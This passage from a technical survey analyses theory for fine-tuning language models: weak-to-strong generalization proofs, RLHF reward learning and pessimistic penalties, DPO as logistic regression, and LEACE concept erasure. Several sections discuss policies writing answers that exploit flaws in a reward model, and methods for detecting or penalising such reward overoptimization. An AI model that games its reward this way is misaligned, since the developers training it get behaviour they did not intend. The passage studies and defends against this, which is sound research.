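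They explain this later decline but don't prove that it must happen. Under the logistic loss, an example affects the weights more when the student's output disagrees with its label. If the student's output is 3 in the correct direction, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output has size 0.05 for a correctly labelled example and 0.95 for a mislabelled one, so one wrong label has about as much effect as twenty right ones. The remaining wrong labels can therefore reverse what the student learned about the hard signal.

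Their test on real images is suggestive at best. They dimmed some handwritten digits to create hard signals and trained a three-layer convolutional student. On average, the student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. That rise and fall matches the theory, but the standard deviation of the student's accuracy across runs was 1 to 4 points.

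This result relies on assumptions about the data, whereas the misfit theorem relies on frozen features. It assumes that the signals are orthogonal, the noise is Gaussian, and enough inputs contain both signals. The student is very different from a transformer, as it has no attention and only one trained layer. Its random initialization is an even larger difference, because Burns and colleagues explain their results by what their student had learned before weak supervision.

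### Keeping old features while learning a new one

Moniri and Hassani include pretraining in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their target function combines an easy component specific to one task with a hard component that many tasks share. The teacher can't learn the hard component by itself, but the student has it from pretraining. After one gradient step on the teacher's labels, the student has learned the easy component and kept the hard one.

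The student's prior knowledge takes the place of frozen features. But one training step can't show whether that knowledge would last through fine-tuning, which usually takes hundreds or thousands of steps. Drift too small to matter in one step can add up over that many.

Awano and Suzuki analyze many training steps. In their model, the true reward is a sum of components, one per task, and each component depends on the input through a single direction. The teacher has learned the direction θ for one target task. The student's neurons for that task lie almost entirely in a known subspace of dimension s that contains θ, but point in random directions within it. The student generates the inputs that the teacher labels, and nearly all of them lie in the same subspace.

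The proof tracks z, the alignment between a target neuron and θ, where z = 1 means they point the same way. A random direction in s dimensions has alignment of about 1/√s with θ, or 0.09 for s = 128. If training used the teacher's output r directly, z would grow at a rate proportional to z^(p−1), where p is larger than 2 and depends on the shape of the reward function. In the simulation p is 4, so the growth rate is proportional to z³, and learning is extremely slow at the start because z is small.

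Awano and Suzuki avoid this by clipping r to a small range and training on r·e^r instead. If the reward function is even (the same at t and −t), the growth rate becomes proportional to z itself, so the alignment grows exponentially. The number of steps needed is then roughly one over the learning rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. The learning rate must be as small as about s^(−3/2), because a few inputs fall outside the subspace and could push the neurons out of it. The student therefore needs about s^(3/2) examples, regardless of the full input dimension. For s = 128 this is around 1,400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

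They also prove that the neurons for other tasks mostly keep their directions, provided each other task has many more neurons than the target task or a much smaller weight in the reward. Even then, the bound on the damage is weaker for neurons that overlap with the target subspace. The simulation used two tasks whose directions had a cosine similarity of 0.3, with 64 neurons for the target task and 512 for the other. After 10,000 steps, target neurons with a good enough start had an alignment of about 0.95 with θ, while the other task's neurons had barely moved.

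In the theorem, the student outperforms its teacher overall because it also keeps features for other tasks, which the teacher never had. The theorem doesn't show that the student becomes better at the target task, since the alignment with θ that it guarantees can't be more accurate than the teacher's. Keeping those other features is useful to a developer who wants to fine-tune a model without losing its other abilities, but Burns and colleagues measured a different effect, in which students outperformed their teachers on the same task.

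Awano and Suzuki also prove that ordinary supervised fine-tuning makes neurons for similar tasks turn towards θ and lose their old features. In the simulation, the other task's neurons reached an alignment of about 0.8 with θ after 20 million steps. The supervised version used the true reward without the r·e^r transformation and drew inputs from all 1,024 dimensions instead of mainly from the 128-dimensional subspace, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels protect features better than true ones. A teacher with no errors also satisfies the conditions of their weak-to-strong theorem, so true labels should work equally well with the same inputs and transformation.

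This proof relies on a known subspace and carefully chosen inputs instead of frozen features, but the theorem covers only the first layer. Awano and Suzuki point out that fitting the second layer to the teacher's labels could drive the output weights for other tasks to zero, since the labels contain no information about those tasks. The model would then stop using the features for those tasks, even though the first layer still had them.

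### Starting close to the answer

Yao and colleagues reduce the student to a single neuron, f(w·x), where w has length 1. The true function is f(v·x) and the teacher is f(u·x), with u somewhat aligned with v. The inputs vary most along one direction, which stands for the main concept in the pretraining data. Pretraining finds this direction by principal component analysis, which needs no labels. The student then starts from that direction and trains on the teacher's labels.

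For a suitably hard function f, a student that starts in a random direction gets nowhere, even with true labels. Its initial alignment with v is only about 1/√d in d dimensions, and the noise in the gradients hides such a weak signal when the number of examples is only proportional to d. A student that starts close enough to v is in a better position. Within some region around v, the average gradient satisfies

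gradient·(w − v) ≥ μ‖w − v‖² − φ‖w − v‖.

Here μ measures the curvature of the true loss and φ limits how far the weak labels can bias the gradient. When the student's distance from v is more than φ/μ, the right-hand side is positive and training moves the student towards the truth on average. When the student is closer than that, the teacher's bias can move it away. Yao and colleagues prove that the student stays in the region and that its expected squared distance from v is eventually at most 2φ²/μ² plus a term for the noise of each step.

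This assumes something close to convexity near the right answer rather than convexity everywhere, which is plausible for fine-tuning a pretrained network. But the bound is too loose to show that the student beats a good teacher. If the teacher lies in the region, we can set w = u in the inequality. The gradient is zero there because the teacher fits its own labels perfectly, so the teacher's distance from the truth is at most φ/μ. The eventual bound on the student's squared distance, 2φ²/μ², is therefore at least twice the teacher's squared distance.

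A teacher outside the region would be further from the truth than the student, so the theorem would guarantee a gain. However, the theorem also requires φ to be small, which tends to exclude such teachers. For the cubic z³ − 3z, a short calculation shows that this requirement excludes all of them when the main direction of the data is only slightly stronger than the rest.

Simulations with this cubic function give more reason for optimism. The teacher's alignment with the truth was 0.5. Students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 improved quickly, but they were already closer to the truth than the teacher was. More convincing evidence comes from a student that started at about 0.4, behind the teacher, and overtook it when the learning rate was well chosen. Students trained for too many steps slowly drifted back towards the teacher's level of error, since copying the teacher fits the weak labels perfectly.

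The guaranteed region is also small, with a radius between 0.6° and 6.1° for the three functions Yao and colleagues worked out, although training succeeded in simulations from starting points around 50° away. A single neuron has no separate features and head, so its weight vector stands in for the whole representation. Principal component analysis finds one direction in the data, whereas a language model's pretraining produces many features across many layers. The theorem doesn't establish how close to the answer those features would have to start.

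## Preference learning with a fixed feature map

RLHF fits a reward model to people's choices between two answers before it trains the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. With suitable fixed features, both methods reduce to logistic regression, which is convex.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

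Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume a linear reward, θ\*·φ(s, a), for answer a to prompt s, where φ is known and θ\* is not. A person who compares answers a₁ and a₀ prefers a₁ with probability

σ(θ\*·x), where x = φ(s, a₁) − φ(s, a₀) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the vector that makes the observed choices most probable. With n comparisons and d features, it satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

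‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ).

Here Σ is the average of x xᵀ over the comparisons, B is an upper bound on the length of θ, C is a universal constant, and λ is a small positive number. The norm ‖u‖_Σ is √(u·Σu), which is the root-mean-square value of u·x over the comparisons, so at λ = 0 the left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences. If the features have length at most L, then γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)), the smallest slope that σ can have on any comparison. γ is 0.105 for LB = 1 and 0.018 for LB = 2.

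The proof combines convexity with a limit on noise. The loss curves upwards by at least γΣ in every direction, so an estimate far from θ\* has a much higher loss unless noise in people's choices lowers it. The noise enters through the gradient of the loss at θ\*, an average of independent, zero-mean errors, each multiplied by its x. In the matching norm, this average has size about √(d/n).

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

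A small average error on the comparisons doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the policy can choose answers that the comparisons barely cover. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four answers:

| Answer | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | One with a₂ |
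| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | None |

The single comparison between a₂ and a₃ is the only evidence about the first feature. The person picks the worse answer, a₂, with probability 0.27. The estimate then gives the first feature a positive weight, and a policy based on it is likely to choose a₁ or a₂ and lose at least 1 compared with a₄. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n is.

Their remedy is pessimism. The bound defines a confidence set, which contains every θ within a distance f of θ̂, where f is the right-hand side of the bound. The pessimistic policy maximises its expected reward under the worst θ in this set. If φ_π is the average feature vector of a policy's answers, its worst-case reward is

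θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ_π − v)‖.

The second term penalizes answers whose features the comparisons cover poorly. It uses a reference vector v because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. In the example, with v = φ(a₃), a₁ and a₂ get a large penalty, while a₄ gets a smaller one because it differs from a₃ only in the second feature, which n − 1 comparisons cover.

The true θ\* lies in the confidence set with probability at least 1 − δ, so the worst-case reward doesn't overestimate the true one. It follows that the chosen policy's reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

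2f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ_(π\*) − v)‖.

The comparisons therefore have to cover the answers of one good policy, and not those of every possible policy.

### What goes wrong when φ is trained

Zhu and colleagues get φ by removing the last layer of a pretrained model. They keep φ fixed for simplicity, but note that it can also be trained during reward learning in their example, OpenAI's InstructGPT.

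The theorem allows any policy, so the language model serving as the policy can be fully fine-tuned, as long as training brings its worst-case reward close to the maximum. If that reward falls short of the maximum by ε, the bound increases by at most ε.

Training the reward model's features can change θ\*, because θ\* is defined only relative to φ. For example, if training rotates two features by 90°, the reward function that had θ\* = (1, 0) now has θ\* = (0, 1). These vectors are √2 apart even though the rewards are identical, so a confidence set built around the old estimate could exclude the new θ\*. Training may also produce features for which no θ gives the true reward.

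Redefining θ\* relative to the final features φ′ doesn't fix the proof, because the proof requires the errors in people's choices to be independent of x, and training has fitted φ′ to those same choices. In an extreme case, a network could memorise the comparisons by giving every preferred answer a feature of 1 and every rejected answer a feature of 0. Then d and Σ are both 1, and the formula gives an error of order 1/√n no matter how many choices were mistakes. A developer can avoid this by training φ′ on one set of comparisons, freezing it, and fitting θ on a separate set. The theorem then applies, provided the true reward is linear in φ′.

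The penalty changes as well, since Σ and the features of new answers both depend on φ. Rescaling one feature for all answers leaves the penalty unchanged when λ is zero, because Σ rescales with it. Training that changes the features of some answers and not others is dangerous. If an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model ends up with the same features as a good answer, it gets the same reward and the same small penalty.

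### How many dimensions a trained reward model has

If training is lazy, the gradients of the reward with respect to the weights can replace φ, but d then becomes the number of trainable weights. With 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.20 for 4,096 frozen features and about 265 for 7 billion weights. Reducing the second figure to 0.20 would take about 170 billion comparisons.

The guarantee is weak even when the features are frozen. Dividing 0.20 by γ gives 1.9 for LB = 1, where the error in a reward difference can be at most 4. For LB = 2 it gives 11, which exceeds the maximum possible error of 8. These figures also omit the constant C.

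However, the number of weights greatly overstates the difficulty. In the proof, d is only an upper bound on

d_eff = Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ),

where the μⱼ are the eigenvalues of Σ, meaning the mean squared size of the differences x along each of its main directions. A direction counts fully if μⱼ is much larger than λ and hardly at all if it is much smaller. Since n comparisons span at most n directions, √(d_eff/n) can never exceed 1, so the figure of 265 is an artefact of a loose step.

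The effective dimension can be much lower still. Suppose 100 directions each have an eigenvalue of 0.01, and the eigenvalues of the remaining billions of directions sum to 0.001. With λ = 0.0001, d_eff is at most about 109 and √(d_eff/n) is at most about 0.033, which is smaller than for 4,096 equally important features.

Zhu and colleagues expect the features φ of meaningful prompts and answers to lie near a low-dimensional surface, and Li and colleagues say the same, citing the limited diversity of prompts. Both claims are about φ, not the gradients. Theorists need such an assumption even when φ is frozen, because Li and colleagues' result on exact recovery of θ\* requires the features to vary in every direction. For feature vectors of bounded length with 4,096 entries, its formula requires more than 8 trillion prompts. They therefore prove a second result that allows incomplete coverage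 but assumes that the uncovered part of any feature vector shrinks as the number of prompts grows. Both results take the true reward of each answer as given, so they don't cover the errors of a learned reward model.

A low effective dimension is not enough for a useful guarantee, because the best policy's answers must also lie in directions that the comparisons cover. In the example with 109 effective dimensions, setting LB = 1 and C = 1 gives a radius f of about 0.31. An answer that extends one unit into a direction with no data then gets a penalty of f/√λ, or about 31. Two rewards can differ by at most 2, so the guarantee is useless for such answers. Gradients of a 7-billion-weight model have far more uncovered directions than 4,096 features do.

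Lazy training is also only approximate. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues prove a version of their bound for nonlinear rewards. It uses gradients at θ\* and adds (α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)·B² under the square root, where α₁ bounds the gradient of the reward in its weights and α₂ bounds its curvature. This term doesn't shrink with more data. With α₁ = B = 1, γ = 0.105 and α₂ = 0.01, the error bound can't fall below about 0.32 times C. If B measures the distance from the pretrained weights, the term is small when the weights move little and the curvature is low, which is similar to the criterion for lazy training. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether nonlinear rewards allow a bound that goes to zero.

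### Pessimism for neural reward models

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to run their algorithm directly on a neural reward model. They suggest that the usual KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, serves a similar purpose. But this penalty measures how unusual an answer is for the starting policy, not how uncertain its reward is, so it can discourage a good answer that the reward model scores reliably.

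Several later methods apply the same penalty formula to features that training has already changed. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty only from the last-layer features of a trained reward model. It justifies this partly by experiments on last-layer retraining, like those of Kirichenko and colleagues, but those experiments don't show that the features can be used to detect when the reward is wrong.

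Miao and colleagues penalise answers that are far from typical SFT answers in a compressed feature space learned with the reward model. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the distance in each direction by the usual spread in that direction, as (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) does in the pessimistic penalty. They prove that penalising answers this way is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning in the learned space. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers in that space. This suggests that trained features can keep such answers separate from ordinary ones, although the exploitation labels came from GPT-4.

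*RewardUQ* (2026) tests more directly whether frozen features are good enough. It compares four types of reward model that estimate their own uncertainty:

- a linear head on frozen features, with an uncertainty of √(φ·H⁻¹φ), where H is built from the same feature differences as Σ
- an ensemble of small neural-network heads on frozen features
- an ensemble of LoRA adapters, which change the features
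- a model fine-tuned with DPO, with random parts of its last layer switched off to produce varied predictions

The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. With a general-purpose Qwen3 model as the starting point, the two frozen-feature methods did worse than the two that fine-tuned the model. The frozen-feature methods improved considerably when they started from a model already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs, and the linear head then scored highest in most settings. So a linear head can work well on features shaped by earlier reward training. This is close to the split described above, where one set of comparisons trains φ′ and another fits θ, except that nothing ensures the two sets are independent. *RewardUQ* measures the quality of the uncertainty estimates but doesn't test whether they improve a policy during reinforcement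 learning.

Other methods don't use the covariance formula at all. With an ensemble of separately trained reward models, a developer can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three approximate or are limits of the same pessimistic reward,

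−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E averages over the ensemble and a smaller β means more pessimism. Suppose that eight of ten models score an answer at 1 and two score it at −1. The average is 0.6. With β = 1 the formula gives 0.18 and the variance rule gives 0.24, so they nearly agree. With β = 0.1 the formula gives −0.84, but the variance rule gives −2.96, far below the lowest score in the ensemble. The variance rule assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, which these don't.

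Ensembles can train all their features, but disagreement among their members has no guaranteed relation to the true error. Hahami and colleagues note that the members can make the same mistakes, and that the variance across only a few members is a poor estimate. With five members, the typical relative error of that estimate is about 71%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of the reward model's intervals by checking them against held-out examples. The standard guarantee doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so it still holds if the features change before calibration. But it requires new answers to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning violates this requirement by design, and the paper notes that the policy will eventually write answers outside the reward model's training distribution.

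A confidence set can also contain reward functions instead of vectors θ. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the reward model to predict the human comparisons well while giving low scores, relative to a reference policy's answers, to the answers that an optimiser would pick. To find those answers, the method samples several from a base model and takes the one with the highest reward. Each update then lowers the reward of these answers unless the comparisons support a high reward.

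On a summarisation task, this raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written one from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on the pessimistic reward performed well without a KL penalty, even though it moved far from its starting point. These results show that pessimism can help when the whole reward model is trainable. The paper's theorem compares the resulting policy with any policy of the same sampling type that the data cover, but it applies to the solution of the optimisation problem, which gradient descent on a neural network may not find.

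Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, change the labels instead of adding an explicit penalty. They observe that if one answer beats another in their only comparison, maximum likelihood makes the reward difference infinite. During each pass through the data, their method moves the labels towards the model's own predictions. The model still learns the true win rates of pairs that are compared many times, but a single comparison loses its influence before the model can fit it. They analyse the method for a small set of answers without features, and report that it also gives better results than ordinary training when the model is a neural network.

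### DPO as logistic regression

DPO starts from a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the aim is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, the best policy π\* gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(a|s)·e^(r(s, a)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β log[π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + a term that depends only on s.

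That term cancels when two answers have the same prompt. Any language model π therefore defines an implicit reward, β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], and DPO fits this reward to the comparisons.

To prove guarantees, theorists often assume a log-linear policy, which gives answer a a probability proportional to e^(θ·φ(s, a)) for a fixed φ. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, show that DPO then becomes logistic regression. If π_ref has parameters θ_ref, the loss on a comparison won by a₁ is

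log(1 + exp(−β(θ − θ_ref)·x)),

with the same x as before. This is convex in θ, and the error bound for the linear reward applies to β(θ − θ_ref).

A short calculation turns this into a guarantee for the policy. The learned policy π̂ falls short of π\* on the penalised objective by exactly β·KL(π̂, π\*), averaged over prompts. For log-linear policies, this equals (β/2)·Δ·VΔ, where Δ = θ̂ − θ\* and V is the covariance of the features under some policy between π̂ and π\*. Suppose that V is at most m times Σ in every direction, and that Σ is invertible. The shortfall is then at most

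m·C²·(d + log(1/δ)) / (2βγ²n).

The ratio m measures coverage. V depends on the policy that training produces, so a developer who wants a guarantee before training has to assume that the comparisons cover every policy in the class. The pessimistic bound for RLHF requires coverage of only one good policy, and Zhou and colleagues draw the same contrast.

Published bounds usually apply to the reward without the KL penalty, and the shortfall then shrinks as 1/√n. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) relates this shortfall to the estimation error and a coverage ratio similar to m. When a known fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random, a modified version of DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% flipped and 25 times at 40%.

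### What a real language model changes

Freezing the network below the output layer doesn't make a language model log-linear in this sense. A language model chooses one token at a time, and the probabilities at each step have their own normalising term. Between two answers, these terms cancel up to and including the first token that differs, but generally not after it, so the DPO loss is not convex even in the weights of the output layer. It is convex for single-token answers. Theorems about log-linear policies treat a complete answer as one choice, which is a stronger assumption than fixed features.

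When the features also change, the loss has another source of non-convexity. Let z be the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. The second derivative of the loss has a term involving the gradient of z that is never negative, and a second term involving the second derivative of z that can have either sign. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) identifies the second term as the obstacle to extending its log-linear analysis. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states that its own log-linear analysis extends to smooth neural policies. Smoothness limits the size of the second term but doesn't remove it, so such an extension would still need the term to be small.

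A large β can keep the error of a linear approximation small. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) expands the implicit reward to first order around the starting weights θ₀. The error is at most (β/2)·M·‖θ − θ₀‖², where M bounds the curvature of the log-probabilities. Because the reward contains a factor of β, the weights must move a distance proportional to 1/β to reach a given reward, so this bound is also proportional to 1/β. This is lazy training, with the gradients of the log-probabilities at θ₀ as the fixed features. A developer who wants the policy to change a lot chooses a small β, which is where the approximation is worst.

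Some predictions of the linear theory have nevertheless held outside the linear setting. Zhou and colleagues study labels that a system flips at random with a known probability to protect privacy, and that an adversary may also change. They prove that the adversary does more damage by acting after the random flips than before them, and their experiments with GPT2-large confirmed this. Like many of the results on weak supervision, the prediction was about which case is worse, not how large the error is.

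### When preferred answers become less likely

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely than it was before training, because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 6, the gap grows by 4 and the loss falls, even though the preferred answer is now about one-seventh as likely as before.

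Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer even when the features are fixed. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, whose single feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the policy starts with equal probabilities. People prefer the second answer to the first, and nobody compares the third. If training raises the feature's weight θ from 0 to 2, the probabilities become 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. The preferred answer has dropped from 33%, and most of the probability has gone to an answer that never appeared in the data.

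The log-linear guarantee rules out harm in this case by assuming realizability, meaning that the true reward is linear in the feature. Under that assumption, the third answer is the best one and the policy has improved. If the third answer is harmful, the assumption is false and the guarantee doesn't apply. So falling probabilities in a full network aren't enough to conclude that changing features caused the problem, and freezing the features would not reliably prevent it.

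### A fixed-feature analysis that predicted full training

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a fixed-feature analysis can be informative about full training. It compares the implicit reward in DPO with an explicit reward model, which puts a linear head on the representation h of the prompt and the complete answer. Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models are often worse than explicit ones at ranking new answers, even with the same starting model, data and loss.

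Razin and colleagues assume that h is fixed and calculate how one training step on a comparison changes the reward of another answer. For the explicit model, the change is proportional to

h(new answer) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)].

For the explicit reward model, the change in reward depends only on the representations, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer usually gains reward too. For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. Each pair contributes the inner product of the representations of the text before each token, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on whether the tokens match.

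For example, suppose that in two similar contexts the model gives "great" and "excellent" a probability of 50% each. If the preferred answer contains "great", the coefficient is +0.5 for "great" in the new answer and −0.5 for "excellent". Training then lowers the reward of "excellent", although the two words mean nearly the same thing.

They also prove a sharper result for single-token training answers. The implicit model is exactly 50% accurate on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training. The normalising terms cancel for single tokens, so training changes only the output weights of tokens in the data, and the reward difference between two unseen tokens stays at zero. The explicit model eventually ranks a pair correctly whenever the maximum-margin linear separator of the training representations does.

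The experiments then used full fine-tuning. In a controlled test, four models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models were both 100% accurate on the original wording. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%.

Razin and colleagues also trained six models with 1 to 8 billion weights on general conversations (UltraFeedback) and on mathematics (RewardMATH). The table gives the accuracy of each type on new comparisons. A change of wording means paraphrases or translations for UltraFeedback, and a different set of mathematics answers for RewardMATH.

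| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Different subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Different subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The analysis correctly predicted that the explicit models would generalize better to changed wording. The kernel is a sum over layers, so the output layer's effect remains when all the weights are trained, and the prediction fails only if the earlier layers cancel that effect. Razin and colleagues infer from their results that this cancellation doesn't happen, but they have no proof because the added terms depend on the network's architecture.

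They also tested other explanations, including that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. One task was to find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but never generated one. Learning to judge answers therefore didn't require learning to write them, which makes the token-level explanation more convincing.

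The direction predicted by the fixed-feature theorem carried over better than its numbers. The theorem gives 50% accuracy for unseen single tokens, whereas the implicit models scored 2% on the paraphrases, which were longer answers. The formula for longer answers allows accuracy below 50% but doesn't predict how far it will fall. The analysis also doesn't explain why the implicit models were 10 percentage points better on mathematics and code after training on general conversations. Razin and colleagues say other factors probably affect how both types of model generalise.

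## Linear concept erasure

Linear concept erasure edits a model's features to guarantee that a linear function can learn nothing from them about a chosen concept, such as a person's gender. Probes and reward models, by contrast, depend on what a linear function can learn from the features. Researchers use erasure to stop a classifier from relying on a concept, or to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on it. Erasure differs from unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data.

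### The linear guarantee

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) consider a concept Z with two or more classes. They say that features linearly guard Z if no linear predictor of Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction. They prove that this holds exactly when every feature has zero covariance with Z.

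Zero covariance means that every class has the same average features, because

Cov(hᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[hᵢ | Z = j] − E[hᵢ]),

where Zⱼ is 1 for examples in class j and 0 for the rest.

If the average feature vector is the same in every class, a linear predictor's average output is too. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss within each class is at least the loss of that average output. Always guessing the average output therefore does at least as well as using the predictor.

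The converse follows from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the best constant guess, which gives each class its true frequency. The gradient with respect to the weights for class j is −Cov(h, Zⱼ). Unless this is zero, a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

### Deriving the LEACE formula

Many erasers of the form r(h) = Ph + b achieve zero covariance, including one that sets all the features to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one with the smallest mean squared change to the features. To derive it, suppose first that h and Z have mean zero. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of h, assumed invertible, and let C be the matrix of covariances between h and Z.

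1. The covariance of Ph with Z is PC, so P must send every column of C to zero.
2. Define u = Σ^(−1/2)h. The entries of u are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Any candidate Ph equals Au for some matrix A, and h itself equals Σ^(1/2)u.
3. The mean squared change is then the sum of the squared entries of A − Σ^(1/2), and the constraint becomes AΣ^(−1/2)C = 0.
4. The closest A that meets the constraint is Σ^(1/2)(I − Π), where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of Σ^(−1/2)C.
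5. Converting back to h and restoring the mean gives

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) Π Σ^(−1/2) (h − E[h]).

With two classes, C is a single vector c, and the formula becomes

r(h) = h − c · ẑ(h)/Var(ẑ), where ẑ(h) = c·Σ⁻¹(h − E[h]).

Here ẑ is the ordinary linear regression prediction of Z, minus its mean. The eraser subtracts the part of each feature that varies linearly with ẑ. It needs concept labels for fitting but not for applying it to new inputs, and it removes only one dimension.

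Belrose and colleagues tested linear concept erasure on BERT features of short biographies. After they erased gender, logistic regression could no longer predict it better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### A concept hidden in a product

Suppose the model has two independent features, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the concept is Z = a·b. The features are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when Z = 1, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when Z = −1. Their average is (0, 0) in both classes, so their covariance with Z is zero and LEACE changes nothing, even though multiplying a and b recovers Z exactly.

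A small neural network can do the same without a multiplication. The absolute value |a + b| is 2 when Z = 1 and 0 when Z = −1. It equals ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b), so two hidden units and a linear head are enough.

A linear rule can still beat chance here if we measure accuracy, which is not a convex loss. The rule "answer 1 if a + b is greater than 1, otherwise −1" is right for three of the four combinations. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its best solution is the constant guess.

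### Which weights train after the erasure

Belrose and colleagues suggested building erasure into fine-tuning, but left open whether gradient-based training would get around it by encoding the concept nonlinearly. Which guarantees survive fine-tuning depends on where the trained weights are relative to the eraser.

If training updates only a linear head placed after the eraser, the erased features don't change and the guarantee still holds. The head's average output is then equal across the concept's classes, whatever the training method.

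Training later nonlinear layers doesn't change the erased features, but those layers can compute products like a·b, and may do so even without further training. To erase a concept from a whole network, Belrose and colleagues therefore fit the erasers in order, passing each layer's erased features to the next layer before fitting that layer's eraser.

Training earlier layers changes the features themselves, from h to h + Δ. If the eraser stays fixed, the covariance of the erased features with Z becomes

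P·Cov(h + Δ, Z) = P·Cov(Δ, Z),

because P was chosen to make P·Cov(h, Z) zero. The new term vanishes only if P also removes the change in the class averages, and with two classes P removes only one direction.

In the product example, suppose an update turns the first feature into a + 0.5ab. Its covariance with Z rises from 0 to 0.5, and linear regression now explains 20% of the variance in Z. The old eraser does nothing, so this signal remains. A refitted eraser would set the first feature to zero, which removes both the signal and a. The next update could then create a new covariance.

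| What trains | Is the covariance at the erased layer still zero? | What can still reveal the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head after the eraser | Yes | Linear signal within task classes |
| Later nonlinear layers | Yes | Any nonlinear signal in the erased features |
| Earlier layers, eraser fixed | Not necessarily | Linear and nonlinear signals |
| Earlier layers, eraser refitted | After each refit, on the data used to fit it | Nonlinear signals, and new linear ones between refits |

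### Training deep networks on erased images

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, tested what later nonlinear layers can learn. They erased the class of each image from its pixels and then trained networks to predict that class. They used simple multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the small convolutional network LeNet, and two modern image architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2. They trained all the networks on CIFAR-10, and the simpler ones also on CIFARNet and a set of photographed house numbers.

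They measured difficulty by description length, the area under a curve that plots validation loss against the number of training examples. A higher value means slower learning. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 after they rescaled every pixel to mean 0 and variance 1.

| Network | Original images | LEACE | QLEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 8.94 | 10.02 |
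| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 6.83 | 8.71 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 4.92 | 5.37 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 8.67 | 9.29 |

LEACE increased the description length by 19% for the MLP and 10% for Swin. The 2% increase for ConvNeXt is within the variation between runs. Quirke and Belrose found that LEACE consistently slowed learning, and that widening the networks barely changed this. But this is a much weaker result than the original guarantee, under which a linear predictor would learn nothing.

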